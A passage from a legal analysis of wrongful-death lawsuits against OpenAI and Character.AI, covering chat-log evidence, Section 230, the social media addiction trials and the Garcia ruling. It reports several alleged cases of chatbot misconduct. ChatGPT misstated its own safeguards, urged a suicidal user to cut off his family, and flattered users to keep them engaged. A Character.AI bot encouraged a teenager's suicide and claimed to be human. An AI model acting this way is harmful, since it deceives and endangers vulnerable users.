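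Joshua Enneking, of Florida, used ChatGPT to cope with anxiety, suicidal thoughts and struggles with his gender identity. The petition to coordinate the cases gives his age as 32 in one place and 26 in another. The 32 is probably a clerical error, because the Social Media Victims Law Center gives his age as 26 and 32 is the age of another plaintiff, Hannah Madden.

According to the law center, Joshua asked ChatGPT what would make its "human review" system report a chat. ChatGPT answered that escalation to the authorities was rare and usually happened only for "imminent plans with specifics." On August 3, 2025, he gave ChatGPT such specifics, writing that his preparations were complete and reporting each step as he took it. His mother's lawyers allege that he waited hours for help and none came.

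They argue that he was asking for rescue in the only way ChatGPT had told him would work. This reading is powerful, but it depends on what Joshua was thinking. Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* strengthens it by stating that ChatGPT had told him such details would bring police intervention, but the quoted answer was weaker and included the words "rare" and "usually". ChatGPT also allegedly assured him that a background check would not include his chats, which may mean that he had once worried about being noticed. His list of steps included calling the police himself. A jury would need the dates and the surrounding messages to decide whether he wanted someone to stop him.

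His lawyers also claim that no human review system existed, which appears too broad. In a post on August 26, 2025, about three weeks after Joshua's death, OpenAI wrote that human reviewers looked at chats in which users planned to harm others. It added that, to protect users' privacy, it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. So ChatGPT's answer seems to have been wrong about self-harm, the kind of case Joshua was asking about.

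This may be a better argument for his mother than the claim that there was no review. If ChatGPT had told him that nobody would come, he might have called someone. The chat can prove what ChatGPT told him, but the family needs OpenAI's records to prove how the company's review worked, because a language model's description of its own safeguards is a prediction like any other reply.

### Getting into the account

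Alicia Shamblin, who had never used ChatGPT, found her son Zane's chats because his roommate suggested looking there. The police still had Zane's phone, so she got into his university email and used it to reset his ChatGPT password. During the last chat, Zane had emailed his brother the passcode to his computer. Other families use a laptop that is still signed in. A family with no device, passcode or email account may have to ask OpenAI or a court.

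Once inside the account, a family can read the chats on screen or request an export, a download of the account's data. The export usually includes a machine-readable file that gives the time of each message, the name of the model and the message that each reply answered. Knowing which message each reply answered could show whether Zane was editing. The exhibit in his case has the times and the text but omits the model's name and the record of which message each reply answered.

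Deleted chats disappear from the user's history immediately and aren't included in an export. Details that ChatGPT saved to memory can remain after the chat is deleted, so a family may find traces of it there. OpenAI may also still hold chats that Zane and Joshua deleted in their last weeks, because both died while the order in the copyright case was in force.

A forensic examiner can also copy a phone or computer and calculate a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change to the copy. The device may hold screenshots, notifications, fragments of chats and a record of which apps were open. In Zane's case, it might show how much time he spent on the other chat site. IBTimes UK's *Parents Sue ChatGPT After Son's Suicide* describes a laptop in the car, which the complaint doesn't mention, so even the device he used that night needs confirming.

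### Records that only OpenAI holds

A user never sees the system instructions, the hidden text that OpenAI places before a conversation to direct the model. An export normally omits the scores from automated safety checks and any notes by human reviewers. The model's name in an export may not identify the exact version, because OpenAI changed GPT-4o several times under the same name.

These gaps matter in Shamblin. At 2:54 a.m. Zane wrote something at least as explicit as the messages that set off the crisis response after 4:08, and ChatGPT offered him another game. OpenAI's safety scores might explain why the responses differed. The transcript also has a blank entry from ChatGPT two seconds after the chat began. The entry may be trivial, but only OpenAI can explain what its system did there.

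The families have good reason to think that such records exist. The parents of Adam Raine alleged that OpenAI could flag messages for human review, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, and their complaint relies on counts of flagged messages. In April 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe alleged that ChatGPT had fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she says OpenAI had earlier deactivated his account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. *Doe Declaration and Exhibits A G* (Doe, 2026) includes emails that the man had copied to her, which she says show that OpenAI upheld the ban and reversed it a day later. If her account is right, the company keeps a record of the flag, the review and the decision.

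### Keeping the evidence and proving it is genuine

A company may routinely delete data, but it must stop once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit involving that data. A California appeals court confirmed this in *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023). Lawyers for a family therefore usually send a preservation letter long before they file. If OpenAI then lost relevant records, a judge could impose penalties or let the jury assume that the missing records would have hurt the company's case.

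Families also have to be careful when they collect chats. In the Shamblin transcript, the conversation's "last updated" date is September 16, 2025, almost two months after Zane died. No message is later than 4:11 a.m. on July 25, so someone may have changed a setting while collecting the chats. Still, OpenAI can ask who opened the account and what they did there. The safest course is to export everything first and type nothing in the account.

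Authenticating a log, or showing that it is what the family says it is, should be fairly easy. California law requires only enough evidence for a jury to find it genuine, and it presumes that a printout accurately represents the computer data unless someone produces contrary evidence. Zane's chats are full of details about his cat, his brother and his hoodie that a forger would be unlikely to know. OpenAI can also compare the exhibit with its own copy. Hearsay is probably a small obstacle. The state's supreme court held in *People v. Goldsmith* (2014) that the hearsay rule covers statements by people, not machine-generated data. The families also mainly want to prove that ChatGPT produced the words, not that they were true.

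### A dead user's chats

Privacy law is less settled. California lets an executor request a dead person's electronic messages, but the company can generally require a court order or proof that the person agreed. Federal law also restricts the communications that companies may disclose. In *Ajemian v. Yahoo* (2017), the highest court in Massachusetts held that the federal law did not stop Yahoo from giving a dead man's emails to the representatives of his estate. It is still unclear whether either law treats a conversation with a chatbot like an email between two people.

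The Shamblins and Karen Enneking are in a strong position because they are their sons' successors and OpenAI is the defendant rather than a third party. Zane also seems to have expected others to read the chat, since he greeted whoever might later see it several times that night.

People harmed by a ChatGPT user have a harder time getting the user's chat logs. In First County Bank, one of the coordinated cases, the estate of a woman killed by her son is suing over his use of ChatGPT and alleges that OpenAI refused to provide his full chat history. Doe's stalker is alive, which gives him a stronger privacy claim. Her lawyers' *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026) asked a judge to make OpenAI notify other potential victims identified in his chats. eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions* reports that the company agreed to suspend his account but, according to Doe's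 lawyers, refused the other requests.

### What Zane would have done otherwise

Even a complete log records only Zane's conversation with ChatGPT. To win, the Shamblins have to persuade a jury that a safer chatbot would probably have prevented his death. OpenAI can point out that Zane had written the note and driven to the lake before he opened the chat. He had also thought about suicide in high school, and a doctor had prescribed him antidepressants in December 2024.

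Shamblin's parents can point to the four and a half hours he spent in the chat. He kept delaying his suicide, first until his drinks ran out or the sun came up, then for another couple of hours, and he asked why he was stalling. A person who waits that long can often still be reached, and he was talking only to ChatGPT. But the transcript can't establish how he would have responded if ChatGPT had refused to continue or given him a crisis line number earlier. He might have called, or he might have closed the laptop and gone ahead. Both sides will need psychiatrists to testify about this, and they will need his medical records and accounts from people who knew him.

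The chats from June may be better evidence that ChatGPT changed the outcome. According to the *Amended Complaint*, ChatGPT told Zane that he owed nobody his presence on his mother's birthday and called it a "power move" to let his father's call ring. His parents had been phoning, texting and finally sending the police to check on him. If ChatGPT helped persuade him to shut them out, it hindered the people most likely to save him. But it also referred him to a suicide hotline twice on June 2, and on July 4 it offered to help him write to his siblings.

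### The demand for full context

OpenAI objected to this kind of evidence in November 2025, when it answered the Raine suit. It said the family had quoted selected portions of Adam's chats that needed more context, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal. When one side introduces part of a document as evidence, California law already lets the other introduce the rest on the same subject.

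The demand matters little for Zane's last night, because his parents published the full chat log. It matters much more for the months before, which the public knows only through excerpts. His lawyers allege that nothing in his ChatGPT history had suggested a problem with his parents, and nobody can check that without reading the whole history. The same is true of Joshua's question about human review.

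The plaintiffs reply that OpenAI already has the context it is asking for. A family can produce the chats that remain in an account, but the company may also hold the deleted chats, the safety scores and the instructions behind each reply. Doe's lawyers accuse OpenAI of withholding information about what her stalker discussed. OpenAI has a fair privacy reason for not publishing such material, but a judge can limit who may see it. The lawyers who petitioned to coordinate the cases expected such orders, as well as terabytes of data and at least 20 depositions of OpenAI staff.

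Judge Murphy's order, published by the Superior Court of California, barred both sides from asking a judge to compel anything while the cases were paused. They still had to keep negotiating in good faith over incomplete answers to discovery requests.

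## The social media cases that supplied the legal theory

Cedric Lacey's product liability and negligence claims closely match the first four claims of a 300-page joint complaint that families filed in Los Angeles in May 2023 against Meta, Snap, Google and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The families alleged that the companies had designed their apps to addict children and had warned nobody. By the Social Media Victims Law Center's count, Marquez-Garrett and Bergman have worked on about half of all such suits. A federal statute was an obstacle to the simpler accusation that the apps showed children harmful posts.

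### What Section 230 protects

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, partly to overrule a New York court that had held an online service liable as a publisher because it deleted some offensive messages and left others up. Under that ruling, a service would have been safer deleting nothing. Under the statute, nobody may treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a user libels a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue the user but not Meta.

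Federal judges in California break the rule into three parts. A company is immune only if it runs an interactive online service, if the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and if the information came from someone else. A plaintiff can go ahead by defeating any part, and plaintiffs use the design argument against the second. Meta publishes posts, but it also builds the software that displays them, and a manufacturer's duty to make a reasonably safe product is separate from a publisher's choice of what to carry.

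### Lemmon v. Snap

The argument had an important early success in a case about a car crash. On May 28, 2017, two 17-year-olds and a 20-year-old died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at about 113 miles an hour. Shortly before, one of them had opened Snapchat and used its Speed Filter, which displayed a user's speed over a photo or video. Snapchat also awarded trophies without telling users how to earn them, and many users suspected that there was one for reaching 100 miles an hour. The parents of two of the dead sued Snap for negligent design, and a trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230.

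In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reversed that decision. Judge Wardlaw reasoned that the parents were suing Snap as a manufacturer, because it could have met its alleged duty without altering anything its users posted. Snap also failed the third part of the test because it had created the filter and the trophies itself.

She wrote that the parents could not blame Snap for publishing other users' pictures of dangerous driving, even if those pictures had encouraged the young men to speed, a limit that matters for later cases. They could still use the passenger's last Snapchat message as evidence that the design had the effect they alleged. The panel did not decide whether the filter had caused the crash.

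Eric Goldman, a law professor who generally defends Section 230, found the opinion hard to decipher. In *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter*, he considered two readings. One was that Section 230 never applies to a claim about defective design. The other, which he thought more likely, was that it still applies when the alleged defect produces content from other users, which would cover most lawsuits. Under the second reading, *Lemmon* would do little for a child who became depressed while scrolling through other people's posts.

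### The product theory fails in Los Angeles

California put its state cases before Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court as a coordinated proceeding, JCCP 5255. The companies filed a demurrer. In *Social Media Cases* (2023), Kuhl ruled that Section 230 did not bar the families' negligence claim, but that social media apps were not "products" under product liability law.

Kuhl wrote that applying product liability to the apps would be like fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole," and she gave three reasons. First, apps are not tangible, and people do not use them as they use tangible goods. Second, the usual tests for a defect assume a fixed object with a known purpose. Everybody expects a lawn mower to cut grass, but a grandmother, a business and a teenager want different things from Instagram. Third, the families were really complaining about what the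 companies did over time, as their algorithms adapted to each child. Judges had treated a printed flight chart as a product, but a mistake in the chart endangered every pilot in the same way.

Kuhl rejected the two strict liability claims, the two negligence claims that relied on product law, and the claim of negligence per se. She allowed the claim of ordinary negligence and a claim that Meta had concealed the dangers. She followed *Lemmon* on Section 230. Endless scrolling, autoplaying videos and notifications at night could harm a child whatever the child was looking at, so the families could sue over those features without asking anyone to take down a post.

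A month later, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in charge of the parallel cases, disagreed with Kuhl about product liability. She ruled that Section 230 did not shield the companies from product liability claims, Law & Crime reported. She found that they owed users a duty as makers of products, according to JURIST's *California federal judge rejects social media platforms' effort to dismiss lawsuit* (2023). But she examined the features one by one and held that Section 230 protected some of them, including endless feeds, which Kuhl had allowed the families to challenge. Goldman (2024), in *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"*, "vigorously" disagreed with both judges and wondered whether either ruling would survive an appeal.

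Kuhl repeatedly distinguished between the platforms' design and their content. In July 2024 she ruled on which features Section 230 barred the families from suing over. When the companies later tried to exclude the families' expert witnesses, she called it unsurprising that experts found some posts harmful to minors. Mekelburg reports in *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* that she let them testify on the condition that the families not try to hold a company liable for allowing that content to exist.

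Kuhl applied the same distinction when she sent the first case to trial, in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025). The plaintiff, known as K.G.M., was suing for negligence and negligent failure to warn. Meta argued that endless scrolling had merely led her to watch other people's content. Kuhl answered that a feature that drives someone to keep watching can itself do harm, and that a jury should decide whether it had. Meta also argued that a warning would have made no difference, because K.G.M. hadn't read Instagram's terms of service. But her mother had testified that she learned of the dangers from a television program long after her daughter started using the apps, and that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known earlier.

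Kuhl issued that order on November 5, 2025. Marquez-Garrett and Bergman filed the seven suits against OpenAI the next day.

### The first trial

K.G.M., whom her lawyers called Kaley in court, was a 20-year-old client of Bergman's firm. Her suit was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge what thousands of similar suits are worth. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google's YouTube as defendants. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction trial* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the jury heard about a month of argument and evidence. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified, as did K.G.M., who said she had started on YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and had been on social media "all day long" as a child.

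Her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplaying videos, notifications, and recommendation systems that continually choose material to hold a user's attention, according to the R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*. Kuhl told the jurors to disregard what was in the posts and videos. That is hard to do, because these features can't hold anyone's attention without content, and it is the weakest point of the design argument. Kuhl's legal answer was that Section 230 does not protect a company merely because the harm would not have happened without other people's posts.

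Meta pointed to K.G.M.'s turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube compared itself to television. According to its data, she had watched Shorts, the endlessly scrolling videos at issue, for an average of about one minute a day.

The jurors had to decide whether each company had been negligent and whether its negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M., even if it was not the only cause. They also had to decide whether each company knew its platform was dangerous for minors, or likely to be, and failed to warn adequately of the danger. On March 25, 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, they answered yes to every question on negligence and warnings. Each vote was ten to two, Good Morning America reported, and nine votes would have been enough.

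The jurors awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. After finding malice, oppression or fraud, they added $3 million in punitive damages, $2.1 million of it from Meta.

Kuhl removed the question of whether Instagram is a defective product from the case in 2023, so the jury did not decide it. Bergman's firm says its mission is to apply product liability principles to technology companies, but it won its best-known verdict on negligence. The families suing OpenAI can therefore cite K.G.M. much more easily for their negligence claims than for their strict liability claims.

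### The appeal and Meta's settlement with the states

Meta asked Kuhl to throw out the verdict, arguing that K.G.M. was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Google and Meta also sought a new trial. Kuhl refused on June 9. She wrote that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform" (Insurance Journal, 2026).

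Bergman said in the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026) that the ruling made it "abundantly clear" that Section 230 no longer protects companies that deliberately choose addictive designs. That is premature, because a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, and Talk 650 KSTE's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reported in July that both companies were appealing. Kuhl had already rejected their main arguments several times, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* notes, so their best chance was always in a higher court.

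States also accused Meta of designing addictive products for children. On August 26, Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories up to $17.1 billion, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). It also agreed to change Instagram and Facebook, according to ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). Meta (2026) called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures. The dispute over Section 230 remains unresolved because the parties settled instead of asking a judge to rule.

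Seven weeks later, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) finds that these cases repeat many of the claims against Meta. The states allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to increase engagement and make users dependent.

Bereaved parents had made the connection earlier. The Star's *AI incites a new wave of grieving parents fighting for online safety* describes a video call, about two years before the K.G.M. trial, in which Megan Garcia told other parents about her son Sewell and his Character.AI chatbot. Most of those parents had also lost children and blamed social media. By the time of the trial, parents who blamed chatbots and parents who blamed social media were lobbying lawmakers together.

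### What carries over to chatbots

The social media plaintiffs' allegations about dependence apply fairly easily to chatbots. The families suing OpenAI describe a chatbot that keeps offering to continue, much like an app's endless feed. They also allege that ChatGPT's memory stored intimate details, much as the apps learned which videos held a child's attention. Cedric Lacey can also model his claims about warnings on K.G.M.'s case, in which her mother's testimony helped get the same kind of claim to a jury.

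OpenAI's motive may be harder to prove. The social media families argued that the apps were designed to be addictive because more time on them meant more advertising revenue. ChatGPT carried no advertising when Amaurie Lacey and Zane Shamblin used it in the summer of 2025, and long conversations cost OpenAI money to run. The lawyers will have to show that the company wanted engagement for some other reason, such as selling subscriptions or staying ahead of Google.

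The cases also differ in the ages of the people involved. Kuhl's rulings and the jury's findings concern what the social media companies knew about the danger to minors, but six of the first seven plaintiffs or victims in the law center's suits against OpenAI were adults. OpenAI can argue that it owed a 23-year-old graduate less protection than Instagram owed a nine-year-old.

Section 230 should be a much smaller obstacle for the ChatGPT plaintiffs than it was for K.G.M., because OpenAI's model writes the replies. Wardlaw wrote in *Lemmon* that internet companies "remain on the hook" for content they create or develop themselves. Under the statute, anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information counts as its provider, which weakens two arguments OpenAI could make: that a user's messages shape each reply, and that the model learned from other people's writing. If Meta wins its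 appeal on Section 230, the ChatGPT cases could survive a ruling that ended many of the social media cases.

But the OpenAI cases raise a harder free speech problem than the social media cases. Kuhl rejected Meta's First Amendment defense because the features allegedly did harm regardless of what the posts contained. A judge could hardly tell a jury to ignore what ChatGPT wrote to Zane on his last night, because those messages are most of the evidence. The more a family's case depends on ChatGPT's words, the more OpenAI can argue that a verdict would punish speech.

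California precedent on the First Amendment points both ways. The judges who rejected the suit over Ozzy Osbourne's songs relied on the First Amendment as well as the suicide statute. They required proof that the music was intended to bring about a listener's imminent suicide and was likely to do so. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the state's supreme court held a radio station liable for a fatal crash during a contest that sent listeners racing across Los Angeles for a cash prize. The court said the First Amendment does not excuse physical injury just because someone caused it with words. ChatGPT's replies to a single user look more like the contest than the songs. In the Garcia case, a federal judge declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

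The families' lawyers can reduce the risk by using a chat log as evidence of what the design did, as *Lemmon* allowed the parents to do with the last Snapchat message. That works best for claims about the safeguards OpenAI allegedly left out. A jury could find that ChatGPT should have ended Amaurie's last chat, or alerted a person, without judging any opinion it expressed. It works less well for claims about sycophancy, because a complaint that a chatbot was too affectionate or agreeable is a complaint about what it wrote.

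## Garcia v. Character Technologies: the first chatbot death case

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died on February 28, 2024, after more than ten months of conversations with chatbots on the app Character.AI. On October 22, 2024, Garcia, a lawyer from Orlando, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google in federal court. This was ten months before anyone sued OpenAI over a suicide. The Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project represented her. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway had to decide whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes, which is now also at issue in the ChatGPT cases.

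### An app full of invented characters

Unlike ChatGPT, which is a single assistant, Character.AI offers a vast number of characters, most of them invented by users. To create one, a user types in a name, a description, a greeting and some instructions, and the company's language model generates the character's replies. Users can also write a persona for themselves. Sewell, who mostly chatted with characters from *Game of Thrones*, used the names Aegon, Jaeden and Daenero.

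In her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024), Garcia alleges that the company deliberately made the characters seem human. The app displays three dots while the user waits for a reply, as if a person were typing. Characters stutter and write "Uhm," and if a user asks, many insist that they are real people.

A companion app is harder to make safe than a homework helper because a refusal or a crisis line number interrupts the story the user came for. Character Technologies can also argue that users know they are making up a story, a defense that OpenAI mostly lacks.

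Users had limited control over the characters they created. Garcia's lawyers created one that was instructed never to kiss anyone, and within a few exchanges she "kissed" the tester. That result helps Garcia with Section 230 because it suggests that the company's own model produced the harmful messages. The company also seems to have had little control over whom users imitated. After Sewell died, his mother found chatbots of him on the app. Her lawyer, Meetali Jain, tried one and told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that its voice was "eerily similar."

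### What the chat logs allegedly show

Sewell began using Character.AI two weeks after his 14th birthday. Garcia alleges that several characters, including one posing as a teacher, exchanged sexual messages with him, although he had mentioned his age in chats. Within about two months he had withdrawn to his room and quit the school basketball team. He later paid for the $9.99 monthly subscription with his snack money. His parents sent him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. Nobody had told the therapist about the app, so the therapist suspected social media.

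The most important logs are of his chats with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen. When Sewell mentioned suicide, the character allegedly kept returning to the subject and asked if he had a plan. He said he was afraid it would not work or would hurt. Garcia quotes the reply as "That's not a reason not to go through with it." The ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* gives a slightly different version that begins "Don't talk that way." Those words make the reply more confused than encouraging, though still dreadful, and the company's lawyers would surely have read them to a jury.

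The last exchange is more ambiguous. Sewell wrote that he would come home to Daenerys and asked what she would say if he could come right away. The character urged him to, and he died moments later. The final messages don't mention suicide, so a filter looking for explicit words would probably have missed them. Amaurie Lacey, by contrast, allegedly asked ChatGPT outright about a method. Garcia's better argument is that her son had already been explicit in the earlier conversation, and the app did nothing in response.

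Garcia had evidence of dependence that Amaurie's father may lack. Sewell wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the character and that they both got "really depressed" when apart. On February 23, 2024, after trouble at school, his parents took his phone away. He wrote that day that he was hurting because he could not stop thinking about "Dany." The journal doesn't rule out other causes, and a defense lawyer would have pointed to his diagnoses and his troubles at school, but the entries are a record from the time of what the chatbot meant to him.

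The logs had an unusual weakness as evidence because Character.AI let users rewrite a character's replies. The word "edited" appears under some of the messages in Sewell's account. His mother could not tell whether the original replies had been better or worse, but she expected the company to have the originals.

### Google's role

Google, which did not run the app, was connected to it through Shazeer and De Freitas, who had worked at Google on LaMDA, an early conversational model. Google refused to release LaMDA to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies, and in November 2021 the two left and founded Character Technologies. In May 2023 Google began supplying the startup with cloud computing and specialized chips in exchange for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion for a license to the startup's model and rehired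 both founders. Shazeer has since moved to OpenAI, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

Garcia argued that Google had effectively helped make the product. She also alleged that everyone involved understood the founders had to leave Google to get around its safety rules. Her lawyers pleaded this "on information and belief," meaning they believed it was true but did not yet have the evidence. A Google spokesman told the ABA Journal that the company had never played a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model.

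In the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025), Conway allowed two theories against Google. One treats Google as the maker of a defective component, like the supplier of a bad car part. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. It would not have been enough to allege that the startup used published research similar to LaMDA.

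The other theory is aiding and abetting, which requires Google to have actually known about the wrongdoing. Conway thought internal warnings about LaMDA could support that conclusion. This looks like the weaker of her two rulings on Google, because Google could know that a type of model is risky without knowing that another company's app is defective. But she was only deciding whether the claim was plausible, and discovery might have turned up something more specific.

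Google also mattered for a practical reason. A startup with little revenue may not be able to pay a large verdict, and Google can.

### The First Amendment defense

The defendants filed motions to dismiss, the federal equivalent of a demurrer, arguing mainly that the First Amendment barred every claim. Character.AI compared the case to the suit over Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution," the ABA Journal reports. Judges have usually rejected such claims against musicians, filmmakers and game companies, because artists could hardly work if they were liable for how the most vulnerable member of their audience reacted. The developers' lawyers warned of a similar "chilling effect" on the AI industry, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Free Speech Center.

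The comparison is partly sound, since Sewell's chats were a kind of fiction. It is weaker when it comes to authorship, because nobody at the company chose the sentence telling him to come home.

Conway first ruled, on a preliminary point, that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech, although a chatbot has no constitutional rights itself. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of the young men it barred from buying beer.

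Conway then asked whether the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants compared the characters to those in video games and to people on social media. Conway replied that they had to explain *how* the characters were similar. The Supreme Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through dialogue, plot and characters. She wrote that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (large language model) are speech.

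Conway relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media moderation. Barrett reasoned that if a company programs an algorithm to remove posts with a certain message, the algorithm carries out the company's expressive choice. But if the company leaves it to a language model to decide what is hateful, it is less clear that a human being has chosen anything. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second example. At that stage of the case, she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech.

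This reasoning could also hurt the families suing OpenAI. If nobody chose ChatGPT's words, they may not be protected speech, but the families would also have a harder time showing that anyone deliberately encouraged a suicide, which they must do to prove a violation of California's Penal Code.

### The critics and Conway's answer

Free speech advocates disliked the ruling. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, starts from the fact that chatbots communicate with people in words. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, calls the court's analysis "cursory" and notes that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades.

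Conway's own order best supports this objection. She accepted that listeners have rights, and she quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the First Amendment is written in terms of speech, "not speakers." It is odd, then, to make protection depend on whether a human chose the words. Someone who asks a chatbot about an election learns just as much whether or not an engineer had the answer in mind. And if the output is not speech, a state could forbid chatbots to criticize its governor without violating the First Amendment.

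Her order suggests two answers. The first is that she held only that the defendants had not yet shown that chatbot output is speech, and evidence about how the model works could still have changed her mind. The second is that a right to listen requires someone to be expressing something. The first answer is better, because the second leaves out the engineers who trained the model and the users who wrote the characters, all of whom made choices that a later court could well consider expressive.

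No appeals court had a chance to settle the matter at that point. FIRE explains that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case.

### When an app is a product

The defendants also argued that Character.AI was a service, so strict product liability could not apply. Florida's supreme court has never defined "product" for this purpose, and judges generally refuse to apply the term to ideas or words. They have rejected product liability claims over video games and Dungeons & Dragons books.

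Conway held that Character.AI was a product as far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not as far as they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app." She drew on a Florida trial court's decision in a suit by a person hit by a Lyft driver. The plaintiff blamed the Lyft app for distracting the driver, and the court treated the app as a product because the claim did not concern any idea the app expressed. Garcia likewise alleged defects in Character.AI's features: the app did not check ages, had no way to report problems, gave characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content.

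Judge Kuhl, in Los Angeles, had refused to call social media apps products. The California families can cite Conway for the opposite view, although neither ruling binds the judge in San Francisco. Conway's distinction between design and content is easy to apply to age checks but much harder to apply to a character's mannerisms, because an app makes a character seem human largely through what the character writes. Conway's answer was that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the design, but a defendant could say the same about almost any conversation on any app.

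### The claims that survived

Conway dismissed only one of Garcia's claims. She also dropped Google's parent company, Alphabet, at Garcia's request.

| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect | Survived | The app is a product where the claim concerns its features. |
| Failure to warn | Survived | Garcia alleged that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the danger. |
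| Negligence | Survived | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. |
| Negligence per se | Survived | Neither side properly argued whether the chats broke a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for a child under 16. |
| Deceptive practices | Survived | Characters claimed to be real people, and some claimed to be therapists. |
| Unjust enrichment | Survived | The company received Sewell's fees and personal data. |
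| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | There was no physical contact, and the conduct was not directed at Garcia. |

Her reasoning on negligence may be the most useful part for other families. In Florida, a defendant normally has no duty to prevent a suicide unless it has custody of the person, as a hospital does, and Garcia conceded that nobody had physical custody of Sewell. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others. That duty depends on what the company released, not on whether it should have rescued anybody, so it avoids the problem Cedric Lacey may face with the California case about the pastors, although a California judge would still have to apply California law.

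Conway did not decide whether she had authority over the founders, who live in California. She gave Garcia time to gather evidence that Character Technologies was their alter ego and allowed the founders to renew their objection after 90 days.

Eric Goldman, the law professor who also criticized the social media rulings, expected the order to encourage more suits. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog, he wondered whether early victories like this one were giving plaintiffs "false hope." Lawyers did bring more cases, but Garcia's never reached a jury, so it is still unknown whether the hope was false.

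### The other families

By the time Conway ruled, Matthew Bergman's firm had also filed a suit in Texas, alleging that Character.AI had encouraged two children to do harmful things. In September 2025 the parents of Juliana Peralta sued in Colorado. Juliana was 13 when she died by suicide after sexually explicit conversations on the app, according to eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits*.

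Juliana died in November 2023, more than three months before Sewell, so her parents could not argue that his death should have alerted the company and would have needed to show what it knew in 2023. But she was old enough for the app under its rating at the time. Garcia alleges that app stores rated it suitable from age 12 until the summer of 2024, when the rating rose to 17.

### The settlements of January 2026

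A court filing of January 7, 2026, showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, both founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. At first the agreement was only "in principle," according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). Conway's court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finish the settlement paperwork or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). In July a Character.AI spokesperson told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the company had reached "a comprehensive settlement of all claims" in the families' suits over injuries to minors.

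The terms are confidential, so the public does not know how much the families received or how much of it came from Google. The public also never saw any internal records a trial would have revealed.

A settlement is a private contract, so it doesn't resolve any legal question. Lawyers can still cite Conway's order, but only a decision on appeal could have bound other courts. If Garcia had won at trial and the defendants had appealed, the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, might have ruled on whether a chatbot's output is speech. The settlement probably suited both sides, since Garcia risked losing a favorable order and the companies risked turning it into binding law.

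### Limits on minors, and a bankruptcy

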